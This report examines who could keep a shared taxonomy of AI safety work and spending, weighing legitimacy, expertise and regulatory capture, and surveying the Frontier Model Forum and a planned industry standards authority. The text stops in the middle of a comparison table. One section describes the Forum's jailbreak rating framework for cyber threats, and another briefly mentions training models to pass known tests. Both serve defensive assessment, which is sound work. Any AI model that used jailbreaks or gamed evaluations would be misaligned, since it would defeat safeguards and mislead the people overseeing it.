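# Who could maintain a shared taxonomy of AI safety work and spending

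## What a shared taxonomy would contain and what maintaining it requires

AI safety work aims to keep AI systems from causing harm. It includes research into why models behave as they do, tests for dangerous abilities, and filters that stop users from getting help with weapons. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability, say they invest in this work, but they do not count it in a common way. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which company puts more staff or money into safety, or whether a company puts in more than it did last year.

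A shared taxonomy would supply the missing rules for what counts as AI safety work and which category it belongs in. It would consist of published categories, definitions and rulings. Its custodian would be the body that owns it, decides its wording, rules on disputed cases and issues new versions. Most disputes would concern the line between safety work and capabilities work, which aims to make AI systems more able or useful.

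### Why comparison fails without one

Companies and researchers have set or proposed targets for safety work that are not directly comparable. The economist Gan (2026) cites several in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to dedicate 20 percent of the compute (processing power) it had secured by then to superintelligence alignment over four years. This means ensuring that AI systems more capable than people act as their developers intend. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a minimum share of compute for transparent safety research. These targets are fractions of different totals, and "safety and ethical use" covers more work than alignment, so a company could meet one target and miss another with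 the same activities.

The choice of total alone can change safety's share considerably. Gan's model starts from a developer that puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Safety gets 5 percent of all compute but about 9 percent of research compute (5 parts in 55).

Even with better monitoring, someone would still have to decide how to classify the observed work. Cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one, as Gan notes, but telling safety research from capability research is harder, and legitimate safety research can advance capability.

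### What it would contain

A taxonomy needs at least a list of categories. Likely ones are interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), dangerous capability evaluations (tests of whether a model could, say, carry out a cyberattack) and AI control (measures that limit the damage a model could do if it acted against its developers). Each category needs a definition precise enough that two people working independently would classify the same project the same way.

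*how we define ai safety tools* sets out how the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University data project, decides whether a research paper is about AI safety. The paper's main subject must be "directly and proximately related" to making AI systems do their intended job with minimal adverse side effects in real conditions, so a short impact assessment in an otherwise irrelevant paper is not enough. The Observatory says that a paper arguing that utilitarian ethics are better than deontological ethics, and that AI developers should therefore favour them, probably would not count.

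A company's budget is harder to classify than a set of papers. A paper has a main subject, but a single training run may serve several purposes, and much ordinary engineering helps a system do its intended job. A taxonomy for staff and spending would therefore also need rules for whether to count people, money or compute, how to count an engineer who splits her time between teams, and which total to divide by. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that has published taxonomies for parts of safety work, makes the same case for training compute, which is much more uniform than safety work. Its *Measuring Training Compute* argues that legal thresholds based on training compute cannot achieve their aim without clear standards for how developers measure and report it.

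People easily confuse a taxonomy of safety work with a taxonomy of AI risks, which sorts the ways AI could do harm, such as fraud, bioweapons or loss of human control. An interpretability team may work against all three, and a list of risks has no rule for dividing the team's salaries among them. A taxonomy of safety work also differs from a reporting form, which is a set of questions for companies. One example is the questionnaire that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs for the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which includes questions on safety research. Two companies can answer such a question truthfully but have different work in mind. An audit is different too, because it tests a reported figure against a rule. Without a taxonomy, an auditor could confirm that a company spent $40 million on the teams it labels "safety" but would have no basis for judging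 whether their work belongs under that label.

### The custodian's tasks

Maintaining a taxonomy involves five tasks, in this order.

1. Draft the categories. The drafters need to know how developers organise their research, because categories that cut across every existing team would force each company to survey its own staff before it could report anything.
2. Approve them. Drafting is largely technical, but approval turns a proposal into the text that companies are supposed to follow, and the approvers may be a vote of members, a board or a public authority.
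3. Rule on boundary cases. A boundary case is work that could reasonably count as safety, as capabilities, or as both. The custodian hears the facts, decides, and publishes its reasons in a form that protects trade secrets but lets the next company with the same question apply the same answer.
4. Publish versions with a change log. Each version needs a number, a date and a list of what changed and why, so that anyone reading a figure can look up the rules behind it.
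5. Restate old figures after a change. The custodian recalculates earlier years under the new wording, or sets out how companies must do so.

Restating earlier figures is the easiest task for publishers of indices to skip. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score how much companies disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 to 40 points out of 100 between 2024 and 2025, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The 2025 edition also added indicators on data acquisition, usage data and monitoring, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Stanford mentions the change of criteria when it compares the two years. Part of the 18-point fall may come from the new criteria and the different group of companies, but the two averages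 don't show how much. Rescoring the 2024 disclosures under the 2025 criteria, for the companies present in both years, would give a much better estimate.

A separate body could collect and check the companies' figures. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose this kind of division of labour in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which is about the use of AI to do AI research. One of their concerns is that this use will speed up capabilities research more than safety research. They recommend that companies track measures such as researcher headcount and the distribution of compute, that governments develop systems for confidential reporting (perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals), and that third parties such as non-profit research organisations estimate some of the measures from public sources. Comparing safety with capabilities research requires a line between the two, but their recommendations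 don't make anyone responsible for drawing it.

A custodian can write definitions without seeing a company's accounts, but it needs a fairly detailed description of the work to rule on a borderline case, and developers may consider that description more sensitive than the spending total.

### How one ruling moves the figure

These rulings can greatly change a developer's reported safety share, as an example with invented figures shows. A developer spends $1,000 million in a year on research and development. Of this, $40 million is plainly for safety work, such as interpretability and dangerous capability evaluations. Another $60 million pays for training that makes a model both safer and more useful. If none of the $60 million counts as safety spending, the developer's safety share is 4%. If half counts, the share is 7%, and if all of it counts, 10%.

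A reasonable person could defend counting none, half or all of the training cost. One could count none because the company would have paid for the training anyway to sell the product, or all because the model would be more dangerous without it. Counting half is a compromise not based on any measurement. A custodian might prefer to count only the extra amount the company spent for safety, but it would then need to know what the company would otherwise have spent, which only the company could say.

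A second invented developer has the same total budget, spends $60 million on plain safety work and does no mixed training. Its safety share is 6% under any ruling on mixed training. That is higher than the first developer's share if mixed training does not count, but lower if half of it counts. If a law set a minimum of 5%, the first developer would miss it under the first ruling and meet it under the second. A company free to choose how it counts mixed training could report 4% one year and 10% the next, with the same people doing the same work.

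Whoever decides boundary cases therefore controls the headline figure. The custodian could reduce that control by having companies report the $40 million and the $60 million on separate lines, so that readers could apply their own rule. Readers could also use the separate lines to recalculate old figures under a later version of the taxonomy, which they could not do for a company that had recorded only "7%". A legal minimum or a ranking still needs a single number, however, so someone has to decide which boundary cases count towards it.

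Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a familiar real-world counterpart to the $60 million. People compare or rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the preferred ones. This can make a model both more helpful and less likely to produce harmful material. RLHF also appears in the one recurring survey that asks frontier developers how many people work on safety.

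### Who gathers the figures today

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from advanced technology, runs that survey for an index it publishes twice a year. For the latest edition, the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, mainly on public documents. The institute sent the companies 35 questions to fill gaps in the public record. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although taking part in the survey is one of the index's 37 indicators.

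In one question, the institute asked each company to name its teams "focused primarily on technical AI safety research", describe their focus and give the approximate number of full-time equivalent technical staff, counting each person once, by primary team. Its examples of such research included interpretability, AI control, dangerous capability evaluations and scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems on tasks too hard for people to check unaided), and the list ended with "etc." The institute also asked companies to distinguish forward-looking research from "immediate product safety", giving RLHF, jailbreak prevention (stopping users from talking a model out of its restrictions) and safety classifiers as examples of the latter.

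This is already a small taxonomy, with two categories and a counting rule, but it doesn't specify how to count mixed work. One company could report everyone who does RLHF as safety staff because RLHF is given as an example, while another could leave them all out because of the phrase "focused primarily on".

The replies contain hardly any numbers. In the 2026 edition, only Z.ai gave a headcount, of "10+" in a Safety Center concerned with immediate product safety. OpenAI named two leaders and listed subteams and projects, Anthropic and Meta named teams, and the published table shows no answer from Google DeepMind.

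Earlier editions do not show a trend. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked Z.ai (then Zhipu AI) the same question, and the company declined to answer, citing confidentiality. For the winter edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), it reported 20 to 30 staff across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams. Post-training, which includes RLHF, is the stage after the main training run when developers shape a model's behaviour. The later "10+" covers only the Safety Center. A reader comparing the two figures might conclude that Z.ai had halved its safety staff, when the company had named different teams each time.

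xAI's reply of summer 2025 was the most specific of all: three people on a safety engineering team and one on product safety. But xAI described the work of the three as both forward-looking research and model improvements such as jailbreak prevention, so even here nobody can separate the two categories that the institute wanted to tell apart. A year later xAI did not return the survey.

Spending figures are even harder to find. The survey's questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams do not cover spending or compute. OpenAI volunteered a figure when asked about its plan for keeping very advanced AI under control. It cited an initial commitment of $25 billion by the OpenAI Foundation, its non-profit arm, to health and curing disease and to "technical solutions to AI resilience". OpenAI did not say in its reply how the sum would be divided between the two. A custodian would have to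 decide whether a foundation's grants count as the developer's own safety spending, and how much of "resilience" is safety work.

The answers show which lines of research some companies staff and which companies are willing to say so, but they are not enough to calculate a safety share, rank the companies by effort or follow one of them over time. The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what companies tell it and must assume that official reports are truthful. Its letter grades reflect expert judgement of each company's practices, not its spending, and the indicators within an area have no fixed weights.

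Nobody appears to have proposed a specific organization to maintain such a taxonomy, so a comparison of the candidates has to rely on each body's rules and its record in related work.

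## How to test a candidate for legitimacy, expertise and risk of capture

Whoever chooses a custodian needs to know whether companies, governments and the public would accept its authority, whether it has the expertise to decide well, and whether the companies it classifies could sway its decisions. Much of the evidence is in documents. A body's statutes show who votes, its accounts show who funds it, and its record shows how long it takes to change a text and whether it has ever ruled against its funders.

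### Legitimacy

Political scientists developed the most useful distinctions between kinds of legitimacy while debating the European Union, which makes binding rules for people who have only a remote say in them. Fritz Scharpf separated input legitimacy, which comes from people's participation in decisions, from output legitimacy, which comes from results that serve them. Schmidt (2012), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, argued that this pair leaves out throughput, the "black box" of governance between input and output, which she judges by its efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (2019) offers plainer labels: political legitimacy for input, procedural for throughput and performance for output.

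A test of who has input into a taxonomy should start with who votes on it. A body that consults widely may still leave the final text to a dozen paying members, so a reader of its statutes should distinguish the people who vote from those who may only comment. It also matters which countries are missing. Of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026, three are Chinese and one is French. If a body had no Chinese members, those three companies would have an easy reason to ignore its taxonomy, because neither they nor their government would have voted on it.

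Throughput concerns what the body does with the votes and comments it receives. It might publish its drafts, the comments and its replies, require people with a stake in a ruling to step aside, and let companies appeal. Schmidt warns that incompetent, corrupt or biased practices cast doubt on input and output as well. If a custodian ruled on boundary cases in private and gave no reasons, outsiders could not tell whether a member's vote had any effect, or whether a company's safety share rose because it did more safety work or because it received a favour.

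A body does well on output if companies use its categories and the resulting figures can be compared. A body that has never run such a taxonomy can offer only its results in related work as evidence. Some scholars also argue that good results make a body desirable but cannot give it a right to decide. A fast, competent body with a narrow membership would do well on output, and a single combined grade would hide the fact that those outside it had no vote. It is therefore safer to grade input, throughput and output separately.

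### Two kinds of expertise

A custodian needs people who understand AI safety research and people who know how to build and run a classification. A safety researcher can tell from a description of an interpretability project whether the team is looking for hidden dangers or for parts of the model it can cut to save money. A classification specialist can write a rule that leads different people to classify the same project the same way, test whether it does, and keep figures comparable over time when the rule changes. A candidate may have only one kind of expertise, as with a national statistics office that has no safety researchers or a safety laboratory that has never maintained a classification.

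Staff lists and publications show whether an organization knows the research. Evidence that it is skilled at classification includes a coding manual, a change log, and tests in which two people classify the same items independently.

In such tests, people can often agree by chance when most items belong to one category. Suppose two people sort 100 projects, each labels 10 as safety work, and they agree on 90. If they had labelled at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 82 on average, since (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The two people agreed on only five safety projects, and each counted five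 that the other left out, which would be a large disagreement in a budget.

A body without its own safety researchers is at greater risk of capture because it has to rely on outside experts, most of whom work for AI companies or depend on them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes this point about lawmakers, who seek expertise from dominant technology companies that have their own interests at stake.

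### How capture works

The modern theory of capture starts with *The theory of economic regulation*, in which the economist Stigler (1971) argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and that the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. He said industries want four things from the state: money, barriers against new rivals, measures that hurt substitutes or help complementary products, and fixed prices. His example of a barrier was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which he said had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, explains that producers win these contests because they are few, well informed and able to organise, whereas consumers are many and scattered.

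A taxonomy would have a similar imbalance. Every ruling would affect the headline figures of a handful of developers, while the investors, legislators and journalists who would lose from a bad ruling each have little reason to attend drafting meetings.

Stigler's claim was too sweeping, as a later assessment in ProMarket points out. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) treats capture as a matter of degree and also describes "corrosive" capture, in which companies weaken rules instead of using them to keep rivals out. Either kind could affect a taxonomy. Companies might press for a definition of safety broad enough to include ordinary product work, which would let them meet a spending target without spending more. Large developers might also favour reporting rules so elaborate that a small company could not afford to comply.

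Groups other than AI companies could also capture a taxonomy's maintainer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists lawyers, media companies, education and health care among the groups that might try to sway an AI regulator. Research groups and charities could try to sway a taxonomy's maintainer too, since their grants may depend on whether their field counts as safety.

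The best evidence on how companies exert influence in AI comes from *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). In January and February 2024, the researchers interviewed 17 experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. They did not contact anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time. Experts named agenda-setting in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture (influence on researchers who in turn influence policymakers) in 10, control of information in 9, and influence through social or intellectual status and through the media in 7 each. They named donations and gifts in only 4.

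These counts show what a small, non-random group of experts worried about, not how often each kind of influence works, and the table may have prompted some of the answers. Most of the experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. Wei and colleagues discuss auditors and standards bodies, but they studied laws and regulators, so their findings apply to a custodian only by analogy.

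*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) used a different method and reached a partly similar result. It sorted 100 news articles into 27 patterns of capture and found 249 cases. The articles appeared around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. The two most common groups were narratives, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and breaches and contentious readings of existing law. Lobbying and press coverage are probably heavier around such events, so the count is a poor guide to ordinary times. Both studies nonetheless put control over the terms of debate at or near the top.

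Controlling the agenda for a taxonomy mostly means controlling its first draft. One of Wei's interviewees thought the stage before a legislative proposal exists might be the most important, because it determines what the law looks like. Another complained that companies choose misleading measures of harm, such as treating demographic diversity in generated images as the main goal of AI ethics. Likewise, if companies supply the first list of categories, later reviewers will argue about the wording of the entries and may never notice what is missing.

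Dependence on developers for information is harder to avoid, because a custodian has to ask them what a disputed project does. Wei's interviewees described companies withholding details of models and training data while publicising favourable examples. A custodian can reduce the risk of being misled by asking for internal documents from before the dispute, or by having outside researchers check the developer's description under a confidentiality agreement.

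A company that pays a third of a body's budget can influence it without making any demands, because the staff know what would happen if the company left. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which proposes that governments license private regulators to sell their services to AI companies, acknowledges that these regulators might help the companies cheat on the government's goals. A candidate's accounts should show what share of its income comes from companies the taxonomy would cover, and the size of the largest payment.

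An individual official who hopes for a job at a developer has a similar incentive not to annoy it. Wei's interviewees disagreed about how much this already mattered in AI policy. Two of them cited Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the developer Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. A waiting period before officials can take such jobs reduces the incentive, but a strict one may drive away the technical staff the body needs.

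Shared outlook is the hardest mechanism of capture to document. People who attend the same events and admire the same researchers may come to see a company's view as common sense, even if nobody bribes or threatens them. Taxonomy drafters might then accept a company's team names as natural categories. Many of Wei's interviewees thought targeted remedies were largely hopeless. Recruiting drafters from different backgrounds and appointing someone to argue against each proposal may still help.

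### Telling capture from useful advice

A body that excluded companies entirely would write a worse taxonomy, because companies know how their teams divide the work and which projects serve two purposes. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation "both inevitable and desirable" for this reason. They illustrate the difficulty with a congressional hearing where former senior officials, by then working for a cryptocurrency exchange, mixed helpful information with points that suited their employer.

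Carpenter and Moss set a demanding standard for claims of capture. Anyone making such a claim needs an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, evidence that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and evidence that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Showing that the industry benefited or had a motive is not enough.

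Two historical cases show why a claim of capture needs evidence. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to increasingly take the railroads' view. The letter shows only that Olney predicted capture, though scholars have often quoted it as proof. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, and later writers blamed established broadcasters who wanted to keep rivals out. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that a closer study found no sign of improper pressure, and that listeners and manufacturers had also supported the refusal.

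Suppose a draft taxonomy excludes RLHF, a boundary case, from safety work, but the final version includes half its cost after two developers comment. The change looks more like useful advice if the developers supplied facts that others could check, researchers without company funding agreed, and the custodian published its reasons and applied the rule to every company. It looks more like capture if the developers sought the change to raise their reported share of safety spending, the custodian ignored contrary evidence, and similar changes kept favouring the same companies. An investigator needs the successive drafts, the comments and the minutes to tell the two apart, so a custodian that keeps them secret makes capture hard to prove or rule out.

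Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases. That is sensible when someone accuses an existing regulator of capture, but a person choosing a custodian is judging a risk and can prefer a body with broader funding without proof of intent.

Some capture may also be tolerable. Moss and Carpenter call capture weak if a rule's benefit, minus its cost and the loss through capture, is still high enough to make the rule worth having, and strong if it is not. A taxonomy that counted too much mixed training, but did so for every company every year, could still show trends. One that let each company choose its own method might be worse than none, because it would make figures that nobody can compare seem authoritative.

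### Speed, confidential figures and survival

A well-designed body can still fail if it revises its text too slowly. If companies report once a year and a ruling takes eighteen months, they will file at least one report before they get an answer. Open procedures add to the delay. Stigler cites a finding that gas sold across US state lines cost 5 to 6 percent more than gas sold within a state because of the administrative costs of federal reviews, including delay. Wei and colleagues see the same tension between broad participation and the pace of AI development. One of their interviewees also suspected companies of deliberately holding up the work of AI standards bodies. Two useful tests are how long the body takes to get from a proposal to a published revision and whether it can issue interim rulings.

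A candidate must be able to obtain confidential figures and keep them confidential. It could obtain them through legal powers, a contract or goodwill, although goodwill has produced few staff numbers so far. An association of developers would have to stop one member from seeing another's budget, and a public body may have to release figures in response to freedom-of-information requests unless an exemption applies. A custodian that leaves the figures to another body still has to protect project descriptions.

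The taxonomy also has to survive a change of government or funder. In a study described by Moss and Carpenter, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees measurably affected the actions of the US Mine Safety and Health Administration, beyond the industry's influence. A public body can therefore change course even if no company has captured it. A mandate in statute is harder to withdraw than a minister's decision, and several funders on long contracts are safer than one who renews each year. An open licence and a public archive of rulings would let another body take over if the first one closed.

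### Checklist

Each answer should rest on a document. Where no document exists, the honest entry is "unknown".

| Question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Who votes on the text, who may only comment, and which developers' home countries have no vote? | Statutes, membership list |
| Does the body publish drafts, comments and reasons, and can a company appeal? | Procedures, past consultations |
| Do its staff know AI safety research at first hand? | Staff list, publications |
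| Has it maintained a classification and tested whether people apply it alike? | Coding manual, test results |
| What share of its income comes from companies it would classify, and how much from the largest? | Accounts |
| What limits apply to staff who move to or from those companies? | Ethics rules, staff careers |
| Who writes the first draft, and who checks what companies say? | Minutes, successive drafts |
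| Has it ever decided against its main funders? | Published decisions |
| How long does a revision take? | Change log |
| Can it obtain confidential figures and keep them confidential? | Legal powers, agreements, past breaches |
| What happens if the government changes or the largest funder leaves? | Legal mandate, funding contracts, licence |

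## The Frontier Model Forum and the standards authority planned by AI companies

The companies that a taxonomy would classify already run an association that writes AI safety definitions. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In 2026 three of the six members began planning a second body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to set standards for how developers test their models. Either body could probably draft a taxonomy quickly with good technical advice, but the companies behind it would gain or lose from its decisions.

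### Who runs and pays for the Forum

The Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues and chambers of commerce. Such organisations exist to advance their members' common business interests, whereas charities must serve the public. The Forum still describes its aims in public terms: identifying best practices, supporting research, and helping companies, governments, universities and civil society share information. It focuses on severe risks, mainly from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from advanced cyberattacks. A taxonomy of safety spending would also have to cover the "immediate product safety" work that the Future of Life Institute asks companies about, much of which lies outside that focus.

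Chris Meserole is the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, and an operating board of member-company representatives oversees it. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six board members, one from each company. Four have titles in policy, public affairs or global affairs. The other two are a director at Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. Governments, universities and civil society have no seats. The report does not explain how the board votes, so it is unclear whether one company could block a text that the other five wanted.

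To join the Forum, a company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, a track record of safety, and a clear intention to contribute. The Forum defines a frontier model as any general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months, either on ordinary benchmarks or in tests of high-risk capabilities. A model released in December 2026 could therefore qualify even if it trailed every other model released that year.

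Several companies outside the Forum could plausibly meet that standard. Of the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind (through its parent company), Meta and OpenAI belong to the Forum. Mistral, xAI and the three Chinese developers do not. All six members are American. The published conditions don't exclude foreign companies, but the annual report does not say who judges an applicant's safety record. If the existing members do, they decide whether to admit their own competitors. A taxonomy approved by this board would do poorly on input legitimacy, because five of the nine graded companies would have no vote on it.

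Member fees pay for the Forum's work. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Programmes accounted for 55 percent of spending in one year and 61 percent in the other, and most of the rest went on administration. If the six companies paid equal fees, each would provide about 17 percent of the income, but the annual report doesn't list individual amounts. As custodian of the taxonomy, the Forum would get all its ordinary income from companies it classified. Its budget is small enough that losing one member could force it to cut several jobs.

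The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million initiative for outside research supported by the Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropic donors. The Meridian Institute ran the fund at first, and the Forum took over after the institute announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round of grants and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. A custodian of the taxonomy would have to decide whether a company's payment into such a fund counts as the company's own safety spending, and if the Forum were the custodian, it would be making that decision about a fund it manages.

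### How the Forum has classified tests, risks and attacks

The Forum has sorted safety tests, kinds of risk and attacks on AI models into categories, but it has not published a classification of spending or staff. That work is still useful evidence of who drafts the Forum's categories, who can comment on them, and whether the Forum revises them after publication.

The closest the Frontier Model Forum has come to classifying safety work is its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from December 2024. It sorts developers' pre-release tests by method and by objective. The methods are benchmarks (standardised tests for comparing models), red-teaming (a structured search for flaws, often by people acting as attackers) and controlled trials, which compare a group of people who have access to the AI system with a group who do not.

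The evaluations differ in their objectives. A maximal capability evaluation measures the most harm a model could help with before the developer adds safeguards. A safeguard evaluation measures what harm it could still help with afterwards, either across the whole system or in one field such as biology. An uplift study measures how much better people do a dangerous task with the model than without it. For example, one group might have the model and another only web search while both attempt steps in making a pathogen.

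The taxonomy is clear enough to use, but some work could be classified in more than one way, which would matter in a budget. The brief lists uplift studies as an objective but defines them largely by their method, the controlled trial, and omits them from its summary table, so two people could classify the same study differently. The brief also separates safety evaluations from commercial ones, which usually measure performance, but a footnote acknowledges that the line between desirable and dangerous capabilities is sometimes unclear, as with the ability to detect software vulnerabilities. A developer that tests this ability learns both how dangerous its model is and how well it might sell to security companies. The Forum did not have to resolve this problem because no figure depended on the answer, but a custodian would have to decide how much of the test's cost counts as safety spending.

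The Forum drew this taxonomy from published research and from safety experts among its members. It does not invite comments in the brief. The Forum called the taxonomy preliminary, but its *Publications* page, whose latest entry dates from July 2026, lists no second edition after 19 months. The page also lists two "preliminary" taxonomies for biology, one of safety evaluations and one of measures against misuse, and no revision of either.

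*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* followed in June 2025. A frontier AI framework is a company's plan for managing the most severe risks from its most advanced models, and a threshold marks the point at which a risk calls for further assessment or stronger safeguards. The report is part of a Forum series on how companies can implement these frameworks. The Forum's annual report names no drafters and mentions no public consultation on the taxonomy, and its publications page lists no revision. The taxonomy is also a weak precedent because it classifies risks, not safety work.

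The Forum used a much more open procedure for its most recent classification, which covers jailbreaks (repeatable ways around a model's safeguards). Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* announced version 1.0 of a method for rating how much cybersecurity risk each jailbreak adds. The Forum argued that without a common method, organisations may rate the same jailbreak differently and waste effort on less serious ones. The same argument would support a taxonomy of safety spending.

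An assessor scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four components, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes in detail:

| Component | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing models or tools offer | The model performs roughly as it would without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The technique works for one action or target only | It works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
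| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person must steer it | A novice can set off an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

The first two components measure severity, and the last two measure likelihood. The assessor combines them into a final rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how much the other scores can change that rating. For example, a jailbreak that only lets someone flood a website with traffic adds little risk on this scale, even if it is easy to find and use, because criminals already sell that service.

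The baseline for capability gain rises as models improve, so a technique that scores 2 in 2026 might score 0 in 2028. This helps a security team decide what to fix first, but it makes trends hard to interpret. Unless someone rates the old cases again using the new baseline, a fall in the number of critical jailbreaks could come from either better safeguards or the higher baseline. A spending taxonomy would have the same problem if the organization maintaining it reclassified safety work as ordinary engineering once every company did it.

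Security experts from member companies helped write the framework. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI provided supporting quotes for the announcement, but Meta did not. Tom's Hardware reported that the framework closely resembles a system Anthropic proposed in July 2026, but could not confirm that Anthropic was involved. If the Forum did adopt a member's draft, that would be an ordinary way to start a standard, but it would also give that member the control over the agenda that worried the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed.

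Anyone may send comments on the framework until 21 December 2026. The Forum says it will review them "in consultation with our members" and add relevant points to an updated version. It also plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, which is the kind of evidence a custodian should have. Readers will be able to judge the Forum's fitness as a custodian better by whether it publishes the comments, its replies and the test results than by the framework itself.

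### From a proposal to a planned authority

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called on the United States to set up a separate standards body under federal oversight. His proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, names the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US stockbrokers, as a model. The new body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Industry would supply most of the money, partly because testing the largest models requires costly computing power and well-paid specialists.

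Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the US market. The body would set the benchmarks that define a frontier model and might update its evaluations every quarter. It would consult developers on the early tests, then develop the ability to write its own, which it would keep secret so that companies could not train their models to pass them. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown if the risks required one.

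In his essay, Hassabis proposed that the body encourage frontier developers to provide "sufficient resourcing for safety and security research", alongside practices such as vetting key personnel. Judging whether a company had done so would require deciding which research counts, and the essay doesn't define this.

TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reported that the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the proposal within a day, although xAI's Elon Musk called it only a good starting point for discussion. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had argued in June for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, but by September Anthropic was discussing an industry body with OpenAI and Google. Those talks began before Amodei publicly called for a slower pace of development on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly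 Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

The plan then lost the federal oversight that Hassabis had made central to it. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited unnamed people familiar with the plans, who said the companies would go ahead without the government and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explained that the companies had first wanted a federal overseer, but a draft White House executive order had stalled. It also reported that the authority would set standards for testing models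 before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. That list does not include categories of safety work or spending.

ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) added that the authority would set practical benchmarks for the three companies' existing public safety commitments and might test models itself. The companies had approached two former White House officials about leading it: Sriram Krishnan, an AI policy adviser, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the Office of Science and Technology Policy. All these details come from unnamed sources cited by The Information.

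The authority does not appear to have launched by early December 2026, and an aggregator's claim of an October launch remains unconfirmed. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article of 2 December republished by Ya Libnan, reviewed the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay. It found "no new laws, no real enforcement" and mentioned no new standards body, though it did mention the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that the companies signed in September. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report published by CNA a day later, covered a meeting about that accord and did not mention the authority either. The signatories had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and to aim for independent board committees to meet by the end of January 2027. The authority may have been incorporated quietly without appearing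 in either report, but anyone choosing a custodian now should treat it as a plan.

### How far the comparison with FINRA holds

FINRA is private and funded by the industry it regulates, but its authority rests on rules that the planned AI body would lack. Its example therefore does not prove that companies can pay for their own oversight.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The authority as reported in September 2026 |
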